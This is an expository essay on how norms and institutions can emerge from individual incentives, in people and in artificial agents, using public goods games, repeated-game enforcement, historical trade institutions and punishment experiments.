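# Institutions and Intrinsic Motivations: Can Norms and Institutions Emerge from Individual Incentives in Artificial Agents?

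## What is an institution, and how can we tell that one has emerged?

Institutions are the rules, norms and shared expectations that shape how members of a group deal with one another. Examples include property, money, marriage and traffic law. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study institutions largely because they help with a recurring problem that economists call a *social dilemma*. In a social dilemma, a group does best when everyone cooperates, but each member does better still by leaving the cooperation to the others, which economists call free-riding. The usual example is a fishery, which is a *common-pool resource*, meaning that it is hard to keep users out and each user leaves less for the rest. Every boat gains from a bigger catch, but all of them lose when the stock collapses.

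Computer scientists have taken up the same problem for groups of artificial agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists institutions among the capabilities that cooperation requires, along with understanding, communication and commitment. It uses the word for everything from informal norms to legal systems. For both people and machines, the puzzle is how institutions arise, since they restrain individuals but only individuals can build and maintain them. Individuals must therefore already have, or develop, some motive that makes this work worthwhile.

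### Convention, norm, institution

A *convention* is a shared solution to a coordination problem, which each member wants to follow if the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Drivers hardly care which side they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. The philosopher David Lewis developed this analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view. A convention could always have been different. For example, some groups greet by shaking hands and others by bowing, and either works.

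A *norm* is a pattern of behaviour that stays in place because of how members of the group react when someone follows it or breaks it. Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, define the underlying phenomenon as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". Queueing is a norm because cutting in line would save time, but most people don't do it because of how others would react. Most people also open doors with their right hand, but that pattern is not a norm because nobody would react to someone who used their left. The reactions that maintain a norm are *sanctions*, actions that reward or punish another agent for its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, punishment includes disapproving looks, criticism, gossip and ostracism as well as physical violence.

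Conventions and norms overlap, since police will stop a driver who is on the wrong side of the road. But people mostly follow a convention without enforcement because breaking it hurts the person who breaks it, whereas a norm can get people to do something they would rather not do.

An *institution* is a system of rules, norms or beliefs that sets the "rules of the game" for a group and produces stable behaviour. Private property, for example, determines who may use which field, how fields change hands and what happens to trespassers.

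### Rules or equilibria?

That last definition obscures a disagreement. In 1990 the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", meaning formal rules such as constitutions and informal constraints such as codes of conduct. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, credit this approach with a theory of how groups select their rules. Sometimes interest groups bargain over the rules, under higher-level rules that determine whose agreement counts, and sometimes groups with better rules outcompete the others. But the approach lacks a theory of why anyone obeys the rules, because it treats enforcement as a separate matter, an added cost.

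The gap is easy to see in rules that people ignore. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) mentions a French law of 1799 against women wearing trousers, which was still law in 2010, when ten ministers proposed repealing it. It also discusses American highways with an official limit of 65 miles per hour, where many cars travel at 65 to 75. Suppose the police fine every car well above 75, some cars around 75 and nobody at 67. Drivers then have a reason to stay below about 75, and the police have a reason to leave them alone. Someone who watched the traffic without seeing the signs would conclude that the limit was 75, and would be right about the limit that affects behaviour.

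Even the people who write rules may not feel bound by them. In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016) imagines a majority leader of the US Senate who wants to change its procedures. The standing rules continue from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a change to them requires a two-thirds vote. The leader announces that each Senate is a new body, free to adopt its own rules, and if a simple majority agrees, the old rules no longer apply. Shepsle argues that North's approach cannot account for this move because it takes the rules as given and assumes that people comply.

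The alternative is to treat the institution as an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no one gains by changing only their own. The economist Andrew Schotter (1981), the political scientist Randall Calvert (1995) and Greif (2006) all took this approach. In Calvert's version, following the institution must be rational for nearly everyone nearly always, given that nearly everyone else follows it. Greif and Kingston give the example of a legislature decreeing that women drive on the right and men on the left. Nobody would have a reason to obey, since obeying would cause crashes. People drive on the right because they expect others to. The written rule can help them form that expectation, but the expectation is what motivates them. Police and judges are players too, so a full explanation must also cover why they enforce the rules.

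Hindriks and Guala think that the equilibrium view, taken alone, counts too many things as institutions. Their main counterexample is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-player social dilemma in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but each player can defect without considering the other, and hardly anyone would call the result an institution.

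So they add conditions, using a small model of property. Two neighbours want the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each. If both stay away, they get 1 each. If one uses it and the other stays away, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. Both staying away is not stable, since either could move in and get 2. The two stable outcomes are those in which one neighbour gives way, but the payoffs don't determine which one. The neighbours can settle this by letting whoever occupied the land first use it. Neither then has a reason to deviate, since a latecomer who used the land would drop from 1 to 0, and a first occupant who stayed away would drop from 2 to 1. If each arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, because the players tie their actions to a common signal, in this case who arrived first.

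Hindriks and Guala do not count every equilibrium based on a shared signal as an institution, because butterflies reach such equilibria too. When a male *Pararge aegeria* enters a sunlit patch occupied by another male, the intruder nearly always loses the skirmish and leaves. People, unlike butterflies, can switch to a different signal because they represent their strategies in symbols, such as the rule "the first to occupy the land may use it". Hindriks and Guala therefore define an institution as a set of *rules in equilibrium*. The rules describe the equilibrium, guide each player's actions, and let a group invent new equilibria. The economist Masahiko Aoki had already defined institutions in a similar way, as self-sustaining patterns of interaction that people represent as rules and hold as shared beliefs, and his comment *A friendly remark on the article by Hindriks and Guala* (2015)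 broadly supports their synthesis.

Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, objects that defining a class of things is different from analysing how they work. That seems fair for definitions, since a historian may want to call a decaying legal system an institution even while people are deserting it. But the analysis matters more for explaining how institutions *emerge*, because a rule that nobody has a reason to follow has hardly emerged at all. The requirement for symbols is harder to accommodate. Under it, a simple learning program, like the butterflies, could sustain a pattern but not an institution, whereas a program that can read and write rules might qualify.

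### A game for five players

The *public goods game* illustrates the problem. Players contribute to a pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among all of them, including those who contributed nothing. For example, five players might each start with 10 units and choose either to contribute all 10 or to keep them, after which the pot is doubled.

If everyone contributes, the pot holds 50, doubles to 100 and returns 20 to each. If nobody does, everyone stays at 10. If exactly one player keeps their units, the pot holds 40 and doubles to 80, so each player receives 16. The free-rider still has the original 10 and ends with 26.

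| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 |

Keeping is better by 6 in every row because a contribution of 10 becomes 20 in the pot, and the contributor gets back a fifth of that, or 4. The other four players gain 16 between them, so contributing makes the group 10 units richer but the contributor 6 units poorer. In a single round, the only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to keep.

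Sanctions can change this. Suppose each of the other four takes 2 units from anyone who keeps. A lone free-rider now ends with 18 instead of 26, which is less than the 20 from contributing. Contributing is then the better choice if players expect such fines, but not if they expect none, so expectations now matter as they do on the road. But fining people usually costs the person who does it, while everyone enjoys the result, so each player would rather leave the enforcement to the others, which is called the *second-order free-rider problem*.

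### Two senses of "intrinsic"

One solution would be for players to care about something besides their units. Researchers who study people and those who study machines both use the term *intrinsic motivation* for this, but they mean different things by it.

In people, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. For example, a pedestrian might wait for the walk signal when there are no cars about and nobody is watching. Westra and Andrews describe a family of theories that define internalising a norm as being intrinsically motivated to follow it, regardless of reward or penalty. Westra and Andrews themselves treat intrinsic motivation as one motive among many, alongside fear of punishment, hope of praise and convenience.

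The other sense comes from *reinforcement learning*, a method of training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents do this at once in a shared environment, each learning from its own reward, so what works for one depends on what the others are learning. The procedure does not require an agent to represent a rule. People may pick up some norms in much the same way. Westra and Andrews describe someone who stands still on an escalator where others walk, gets jostled, and comes to prefer walking.

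An agent's *extrinsic reward* is the payoff it gets from the environment or the experimenter. An intrinsic reward is an additional term that the agent generates itself, and the agent learns from the sum of the two. In the five-player game, the units are extrinsic. Keeping them gains an agent 6, so if a programmer added an intrinsic penalty of 7 for keeping them, the agent would learn to contribute. The penalty is intrinsic only because the agent generates it, even though a programmer chose its size, and the agent doesn't have to enjoy giving.

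### Three tests for a norm

Suppose five agents have played for a thousand rounds and all of them now contribute. Whether they have a norm depends on what keeps them contributing. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a way to find out without assuming anything about the agents' inner workings. Many definitions of a norm presuppose human psychology, such as shared intentions or beliefs about other people's beliefs, so they would exclude any norm that machines sustain by other means.

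Their starting point is Westra and Andrews's socially maintained regularity. For them social maintenance has three ingredients. Agents must be able to affect one another. Each must have a *stake*, something it acts as if it cares about. And agents must have some means of helping or harming one another's stakes. In the game with fines, the units are the stake and the fines are the means. Three tests follow, which an experimenter can run on any group of agents:

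1. Regularity: does behaviour across the group become more alike?
2. Social maintenance: if agents lose the means to affect one another's stakes, does the regularity vanish?
3. Multiple equilibria: over many runs under similar conditions, do different runs settle on different regularities?

Earlier researchers on artificial societies usually said a norm had emerged once a set share of the population, anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent, had adopted a behaviour. The game without fines shows why this test is not enough. Five agents that care only about their own units will all end up keeping them. But each does so because keeping earns it 6 more units whatever the others do, and the others' reactions play no part in maintaining the pattern. Anagnou and Salge call this *environmental scaffolding*. Another example is animals in a dry landscape all drinking at the only water source.

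The need for the multiple-equilibria test is less obvious, and their example comes from finance. High-frequency trading firms use computers to react to price changes within milliseconds. The fastest firm takes the profit, so firms pay for speed. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links at 8.5 milliseconds soon made the cable obsolete. The speed of light limits how short the round trip can get. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in global equity markets.

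This race passes the first two tests. All the firms invest in speed because of one another. A slow firm loses money to its rivals, and a firm without rivals would have no use for the extra milliseconds. But the firms never settled on speed over some alternative. If they all held back, the first one to defect would undo the arrangement, and no firm can punish another for being fast. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blame the design of the market, in which exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. They propose holding auctions at fixed intervals instead, such as every tenth of a second. Under the existing design, every run of the system would end in the same race for speed. Anagnou and Salge call this *social scaffolding*, meaning that the agents hold one another to a pattern, but the structure of their interaction makes it the only one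 possible.

In sharecropping, a landowner and a labourer split the harvest. Sharing spreads the risk of a bad year, which helps explain why such contracts are common, but it doesn't determine how much each person gets. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even ones with similar soil and rainfall. Researchers can't rerun a society, so they have to use comparisons like this in place of the repeated runs that are easy with software.

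Internalised norms seem to fail the social-maintenance test, because the pedestrian still waits at the empty crossing when no sanction is possible. Anagnou and Salge, following Westra and Andrews, count such a pattern as a norm if members of the same community once maintained it through their reactions. This is sensible, but it means that the observer needs a record of the group's history as well as the experiment. With language models, which may inherit stakes from their training on human text, that history may belong to a community the model was never part of. Learning agents are also hard to interpret in practice, because if five of them go on contributing after the fines end, they may have internalised something, or they may just need more rounds to discover that they now do better by keeping their resources.

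By these criteria, however, the agents with the built-in penalty of 7 cooperate without having a norm. They all contribute and would continue to do so without fines, but no agent's reactions ever kept the others contributing, and every run ends the same way. An intrinsic motive can make cooperation worthwhile for each agent separately, as the penalty does here, but a norm can develop only from a motive that leads agents to respond to what the others do.

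## Can self-interest alone sustain an institution?

Self-interest can make players respond to one another, provided they meet more than once. In a single round of the five-player game, the others learn that somebody kept their units only when it is too late to respond. If the same five play again, each can make their next contribution depend on what happened in the first round.

Suppose all five players contribute as long as everyone has contributed in every earlier round, and keep forever once anyone has kept. A player who follows this rule earns 20 each round. A player who breaks it earns 26 once and then 10 in every later round, because the others have stopped contributing. Breaking the rule therefore gains a player 6 units once but loses them 10 in every later round.

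Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much the player cares about later rounds. Economists express this with a *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A unit in the next round is worth δ units now, a unit in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. Earning 20 in every round is then worth 20/(1 − δ) in total, and contributing pays if

20/(1 − δ) ≥ 26 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 20 ≥ 26 − 16δ, so δ must be at least 6/16, or 0.375. The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. Players would then contribute even if each round had a 60 per cent chance of being the last. The threat is also believable, because once the other four keep, the fifth does best by keeping too.

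This pattern would pass the tests that Anagnou and Salge proposed for a norm, even though the players care only about units. The players would stop contributing if they could no longer affect one another's later payoffs, and another group of five might never start.

For the argument to work, the players must be patient and must not know when the game will end. If everyone knows that round 100 is the last, nobody has a reason to contribute in it. Since nobody will contribute in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, nobody has a reason to contribute in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

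The players also need to notice free-riding quickly. If the others take two rounds to notice a free-rider, the free-rider collects 26 twice, and the required discount factor rises to about 0.61. If they take five rounds, it rises to about 0.82. Mistakes can also end cooperation. If each player accidentally keeps in one round out of a hundred, cooperation will last only about 20 rounds on average. The group could agree to stop contributing for one round after a violation, but this milder threat works only if the discount factor is at least 0.6.

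Patience can make many other outcomes stable too. Roughly, the *folk theorem*, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in a general form in 1986, says that almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if players are patient enough and each gets more than they could guarantee on their own, which in this game is 10. For example, four players might contribute and earn 16 each while the fifth never contributes and earns 26. If the four expect cooperation to end as soon as one of them stops, continuing to contribute is in each one's interest when the discount factor is at least 0.5. Everyone keeping forever is also an equilibrium. Self-interest can therefore explain why a cooperative arrangement lasts, but a group may just as easily settle on an unfair arrangement or fail to cooperate at all.

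### Who pays for the punishment?

Ending cooperation hurts the players who cooperated as well as the free-rider. Fines fall only on the free-rider, but the earlier example assumed that imposing them costs nothing. Suppose instead that after each round, every other player can pay 1 unit to fine a free-rider 3 units. If all four do so, the free-rider ends with 26 − 12 = 14, less than the 20 it would have earned by contributing.

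But three fines would leave the free-rider with 17, which is also below 20. Any one of the four can therefore save a unit by not fining, and free-riding will still be worse than contributing. All four have this incentive, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. If three of them stop fining, the free-rider ends with 23, more than an honest contributor.

The group could also punish anyone who fails to punish. But Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that this leaves the punisher worse off too, so somebody would have to punish those who neglect this second duty, and so on without end.

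One reply is that punishment costs little once it works. If someone free-rides in one round out of a hundred, being willing to fine them costs a player 0.01 units a round on average, while cooperation adds 10 units a round. Even a weak motive could outweigh so small a cost, so this is a good explanation of how enforcement survives but a poor one of how it begins. When the other four players all keep, a lone punisher pays 4 units a round to fine them, and they still keep because the fine of 3 is less than the 6 they gain. The reply also leaves out the cost of monitoring. If players must pay to find out who contributed, they pay in every round, even when everyone contributed.

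### Making enforcement worth the enforcer's while

The problem would disappear if punishing were in the punisher's own interest. The economic historian Avner Greif thinks the Maghribi traders achieved this. They were Jewish merchants from Muslim North Africa, Sicily and Spain who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could save the cost of a voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

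According to Greif, the traders dealt with this by forming a coalition. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) set out his account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* before disputing it. Members hired only other members as agents, and none would hire an agent who had cheated a fellow member. If a known cheat hired an agent, that agent could cheat him without damaging his own reputation.

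Merchants had a selfish reason to join the boycott, because it was cheaper to hire an agent with a clean record. An agent stays honest if he expects to earn more from future work than he could steal today. A known cheat can expect little future work from other merchants, so he has less to lose, and a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

It is less clear that the traders relied on this arrangement. Most of the evidence comes from letters and other documents that survived in a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat. Edwards and Ogilvie found that the traders took disputes to Jewish courts and sometimes to Muslim judges, and that the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In the published version of their article, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), they concluded that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition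 existed. They accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates, but say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, rejects each of his critics' empirical claims. He maintains that group-wide reputation was particularly important among the Maghribis, whereas traders in Genoa relied more on courts and on the relationship between the two parties. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif adds that his critics called the legal system the main means of enforcement in 2008, but by 2012 thought the evidence could not settle how important it was. Goldberg (2012), drawing on letters, accounts and court testimony, describes merchants who used both gossip and the law. The case is good evidence that reputation helped to enforce contracts, but not that it could have done so without courts.

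A boycott also requires traders to know whom to avoid. This is hard when merchants come from distant places and rarely meet the same partner twice, as at the fairs held in the Champagne region of France in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants there could bring disputes before a judge, but the judge had no power over someone who had already gone home. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a model to explain how such a judge could be useful. The model helps explain enforcement, which North's definition of institutions as rules left as a separate matter.

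Each trade in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If traders know how their partners have behaved, honest trade can be an equilibrium even when no pair meets often, because the next partner can punish a cheater. If they know nothing about their partners and never meet the same one again, they always cheat.

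The judge, or "law merchant", supplies just enough information to restore honesty. Before trading, each partner can pay a fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If one partner then cheats, the victim can pay to appeal, and the judge orders the cheat to pay damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records any unpaid judgment, and other merchants then refuse to trade honestly with that person.

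In the hardest case for which Milgrom and colleagues give numbers, cheating earns 7, asking the judge costs a third of a unit and an appeal costs 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the incentives just balance:

- A cheat gains 6 more than an honest trader, so damages that cost the cheat 6 cancel the gain.
- Half of that payment disappears in the transfer, so the victim receives 3, which covers the cost of the appeal.
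- Future honest trade is worth two-thirds of a unit each round, or 6 in total at this discount factor, so the cheat does no worse by paying than by losing access to trade.

Traders have a reason to ask the judge, since those who don't ask cannot appeal, so their partners cheat them. Traders lose nothing by refusing to deal honestly with a blacklisted merchant, since that merchant will cheat anyway. When the system works, nobody cheats and the only running cost is the fee for asking.

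The basic model assumes an honest judge. A dishonest one could threaten to damage a merchant's reputation unless the merchant paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, because a judge's business is valuable and depends on a reputation for honesty, but they do not cover every form of extortion.

The history is also in dispute. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some researchers doubt that the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. The model still shows that a judge without police could keep self-interested traders honest, even if the judges at Champagne had public authority behind them.

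### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

The accounts of Greif's coalition and the law merchant both assume that everyone knows what cheating is. In real disputes this is often less clear. If a seller delivers a day late, or sends goods the buyer thinks are of poor quality, other merchants may not agree that the buyer has a complaint. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, argue that law can solve this problem, even without police, by giving people a shared way to classify behaviour as wrongful or not. They call this a *common logic*. It might come from a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village.

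Their model has one seller and two buyers who pay in advance. The seller can save the cost of proper delivery by cheating one of them, and the buyers can respond by refusing to buy for one round. Suppose the price is 10, proper delivery costs the seller 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. Serving both buyers honestly for two rounds is worth 19 to the seller. Cheating one buyer and losing that buyer's next purchase is worth 19.5, so a boycott by that buyer alone does not deter cheating. If both buyers stay away in the second round, cheating is worth only 15, so each buyer needs the other's help to deter it.

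A buyer who has not been cheated loses a profitable purchase by joining the boycott. But joining shows the other buyer and the seller that the common logic is still worth supporting. If either buyer fails to join, the others conclude that joint boycotts have ended, and the seller can cheat both buyers from then on. A sufficiently patient buyer will therefore defend the other out of self-interest, as long as the common logic also condemns enough of the wrongs that this buyer worries about.

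Hadfield and Weingast avoid a rule of punishing people who fail to punish because, they argue, it is hard to give anyone a reason to follow such a rule except that it is part of the equilibrium. They also do not want to assume that people like fairness. In a later review of theories of law, they criticize this assumption because it does not explain where that preference came from.

Their solution depends on both buyers being indispensable. In the game with fines, the fourth punisher could stop without consequences because three were enough. If there were more buyers than a boycott needs, they would be tempted to drop out in the same way. The model therefore fits a small group of important customers better than a large town.

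A common logic also works only if people accept it. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models people who either judge others for themselves or rely on an institution's public ratings. Reliance on the institution can spread as people copy one another, depending on the institution's size and how much antisocial behaviour it tolerates.

### Solving a hard problem through an easier one

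In rural Japan, villagers had to protect communal forests from overuse. Each villager gained by taking more, and it was hard to tell who did. The villages hired monitors, called detectives, to catch and fine offenders. A detective could take bribes or impose unfair fines, but the villagers were likely to notice, and the detective would then lose their good reputation.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The social leverage effect* to argue that an institution can turn a weak concern for reputation into a strong incentive. Keeping the detectives honest was also a cooperation problem, but an easier one than protecting the forest directly.

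Their mathematical model contains long-lived *actors*, and *choosers* who each appear only once. In some rounds, a chooser decides whether to trust an actor. Trust benefits the actor, who can then honour it at a cost or cheat. In other rounds, the actor can pay a smaller amount into an institution, which uses the money to punish cheats and make cheating easier to detect. Actors get no direct return from these payments. They pay because choosers sometimes observe who contributed and prefer to trust those actors. This preference is also selfish, because contributing is a sign of patience, and patient actors are more likely to honour trust.

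In the paper's numerical example, choosers have a one-in-four chance of observing how an actor treated a previous partner and a three-in-four chance of observing the actor's contributions to the institution. Contributing lowers an actor's payoff by a third as much as honouring trust does. Suppose that actors meet choosers in half of all rounds, that being trusted is worth 2 and that honouring trust lowers the payoff by 0.5. Even if choosers distrust anyone without a record, which is the case most favourable to cooperation, the model's formula requires a discount factor of at least 2. This is impossible, so reputation alone cannot produce any cooperation.

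If an institution produces 3 units of incentives for each unit it receives, divided equally between punishment and monitoring, and nine in ten actors contribute, the discount factor needed to honour trust falls to about 0.44. Contributing requires a discount factor of only about 0.25, so many actors who would never have honoured trust without the institution are willing to contribute to it. But if the institution produces only a third of a unit for each unit it receives, honouring trust still requires a discount factor of about 1.6, so cooperation remains impossible.

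Even an efficient institution fails if too few people are patient, because it then collects too little. Lie-Panis and colleagues describe patience as a form of intrinsic motivation to cooperate, although a patient actor in their model still cooperates for its own future benefit. They cite a study of 23 societies that found better institutions where people were more honest without incentives. That fits the model, but good institutions might also make people more honest. The model doesn't let anyone subvert the institution for private gain, which is a serious omission because so much depends on the detectives.

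Reputation can support rewards as well as punishments. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* (Pal and Hilbe, 2022) models agents that can reward either social or antisocial behaviour. When agents gained a reputation for how they rewarded others, evolution favoured those that cooperated and rewarded cooperation.

### Stable rules can be bad rules

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied strategies that punish both people who break a rule and people who fail to punish, an arrangement known as a *metanorm*. Such strategies can make cooperation stable in large groups, but they can stabilise behaviour that benefits nobody equally well, so a rule that lasts is not necessarily worth enforcing.

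Suppose the rule in the five-player game requires everyone to burn 5 units each round. The other four players fine anyone who refuses a total of 12, and anyone who fails to fine a refuser also loses 12. Burning 5 and paying 1 to fine someone are each better than losing 12, so nobody gains by resisting alone. The group would be better off without the rule, but its members have the same reasons to obey it as they would a useful one.

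If many rules can be stable, something other than stability must determine which one a group adopts. In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), the political scientist Jack Knight argued that bargaining power often does. People who would lose little without an agreement can hold out for the rule they prefer, while those who would lose more accept a rule that is worse for them. Once everyone expects others to follow the rule, even the people it disadvantages do best by complying.

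The equilibrium in which four players support a fifth is an example. Suppose there are no fines, and one player has a large private income and can credibly refuse to ever contribute. The other four can cooperate among themselves and earn 16 each, or give up and earn 10. They cooperate, and the rich player collects 26. All five earn more than they would without an institution, but the rich player gains the most despite needing it least.

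Hadfield and Weingast reach a similar conclusion about their own model. A common logic must protect the buyers whose boycott is needed to deter the seller. If two members of an elite can deter the seller alone, the law can ignore wrongs against a peasant and remain stable. Self-interest gives people a reason to protect those whose help they need, but not necessarily everyone the rules affect.

### Does every solution create another dilemma?

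Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind doubt that institutions ever remove social dilemmas altogether. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), they argue that dilemmas have a "no-free lunch" property, meaning that solving one creates another elsewhere. A village can hire watchmen to protect its pasture, but it must then make sure they do their job. The researchers regard this as a possible source of progress, since each new problem pushes a society to invent another institution.

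Leibo and colleagues consider several models that seem to avoid the regress. In one, punishment takes little effort because violations are rare. They answer that this doesn't help where monitoring takes a lot of effort, as it does for many shared resources. In another, people punish together, so that no individual has to do much, but they object that this leaves out the work of organising the group. In a third, people's reputation in one activity affects how others treat them in another. This gives people more reason to behave well, but also more reason to fake a good reputation, so the group needs a reliable way to assign reputations.

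These replies show that enforcement always takes resources, but this creates a social dilemma only if individuals do better by leaving enforcement to others. In the law merchant model, traders pay to ask about their partners because they would lose more by not asking. Leibo and colleagues concede that the rival models may explain some cases, especially where monitoring takes few resources, and they list a formal statement of their claim as an open question. For now, the claim is not a general law but a useful warning to look for hidden demands on resources, such as those behind the law merchant model's assumption of an honest judge.

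Even when a new dilemma appears, it can be much smaller than the old one, which is how the village detectives helped. In the five-player game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 6 units per round, while being willing to fine free-riders lowers it by 0.01 if violations are rare. A purely selfish player would still opt out of fining to save the 0.01, but a slight dislike of free-riders would be enough to change that choice. In experiments, many people pay to punish free-riders even when they gain nothing from it.

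## Which motives lead people to follow and enforce rules?

People who live under a rule must decide whether to follow it and what to do when someone else breaks it. *The Evolutionary Psychology of War* draws this distinction for fighting, where people decide whether to take part and whether to make others take part. Fear of punishment can lead people to follow a rule, but the review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that this leaves the second-order free-rider problem of why anyone punishes.

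### Putting a number on a motive

In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a simple way to include such motives in a game. They add a *delta parameter* to the material payoffs to represent what a person gains by keeping a rule or loses by breaking it. An external delta comes from other people's reactions, such as praise or a scowl, and an internal delta comes from the person's own feelings, such as pride or guilt.

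In the five-player game, a player gains 6 units by keeping instead of contributing, so contributing is the better choice if the guilt of keeping feels worse than losing 6 units, even when nobody is watching and there are no fines. Guilt equivalent to losing 5 units is too weak on its own, but it is enough if the player also expects one fine of 3, because the two add up to 8.

Enforcement needs a smaller delta than contributing does, because fining a free-rider costs only 1 unit. A motive far too weak to make someone contribute can still make them punish.

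A theorist can explain any behavior by assuming a large enough delta, so the idea is useful only with independent evidence about what people feel and when they act on it. Much of that evidence comes from experiments.

### Talk and fines in a commons

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people could manage a common-pool resource without an outside authority. Eight people in each group repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid well until the group put too much into it. In some groups, members could talk, either once or repeatedly. In others, they could pay to fine one another, and in some they could do both.

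Without talk or fines, groups that had many tokens to invest made only about 21 per cent of the extra profit available from the resource. Repeated talk raised this to 73 per cent, although nobody could enforce a promise. Fines without talk raised it to 37 per cent, but only 9 per cent remained after subtracting the fines and the fees for imposing them. The most successful groups talked once and chose to adopt their own system of fines. They made 93 per cent, and kept 90 per cent after these costs because they seldom had to fine anyone.

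Ostrom and other researchers at Arizona State and Indiana universities later had people collect tokens from a shared screen. Their result is the headline of a press report, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Janssen, Lee and Tyson note that conventional economic theory predicted that neither unenforceable promises nor costly fines would have an effect, but that researchers have replicated the effects of both in various social dilemmas.

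These results don't show that people punish for its own sake. In the 1992 experiment, the same people played together without knowing how many rounds there would be, so a selfish player could hope to profit later from punishing someone now.

### Punishing with nothing to gain

Fehr and Gächter (2000) removed that possibility in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each token a student contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every group member, including the contributor, who therefore lost 0.6. Everyone knew the game would last exactly ten rounds.

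The students played one ten-round game without punishment and another in which they could see what each member had contributed and pay to reduce anyone's earnings. One punishment point cost 1 token and took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. The cost rose steeply, to 30 tokens for the ten points that took everything. The computer shuffled the order in which it displayed the other members, so nobody could build up a reputation. Some groups stayed together, while others changed at random every round.

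If everyone is selfish and knows that the others are too, nobody will punish or contribute in any round, but the students behaved very differently.

| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

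People who contributed less than the rest of their group received most of the punishment. In the groups that stayed together, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which cut their earnings for the round by about two-thirds. After being punished, members who had held something back gave more in the next round 89 per cent of the time.

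Punishment lowered groups' earnings at first. Groups with fixed membership earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, but groups with changing membership did so only in the last two rounds. The money punishers spent in the changing groups therefore mainly benefited strangers.

In 2002 Fehr and Gächter ran a version in which nobody met the same person twice, and again found that cooperation flourished with punishment and broke down without it. They concluded in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* that the immediate cause of punishment was negative emotion towards free-riders. Anger fits these results well, because an angry person can want to punish someone even when doing so can bring them no future benefit.

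### Why a mixture of motives matters

Ostrom drew on experiments like these to argue in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000) that groups contain several types of people. *Rational egoists* care only about their own payoffs. *Conditional cooperators* contribute if they expect enough others to do so. *Willing punishers* will rebuke free-riders or pay to fine them. A conditional cooperator may also be a willing punisher.

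Urs Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr found direct evidence for conditional cooperation in 2001, when they asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more as the others gave more, and about 30 per cent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

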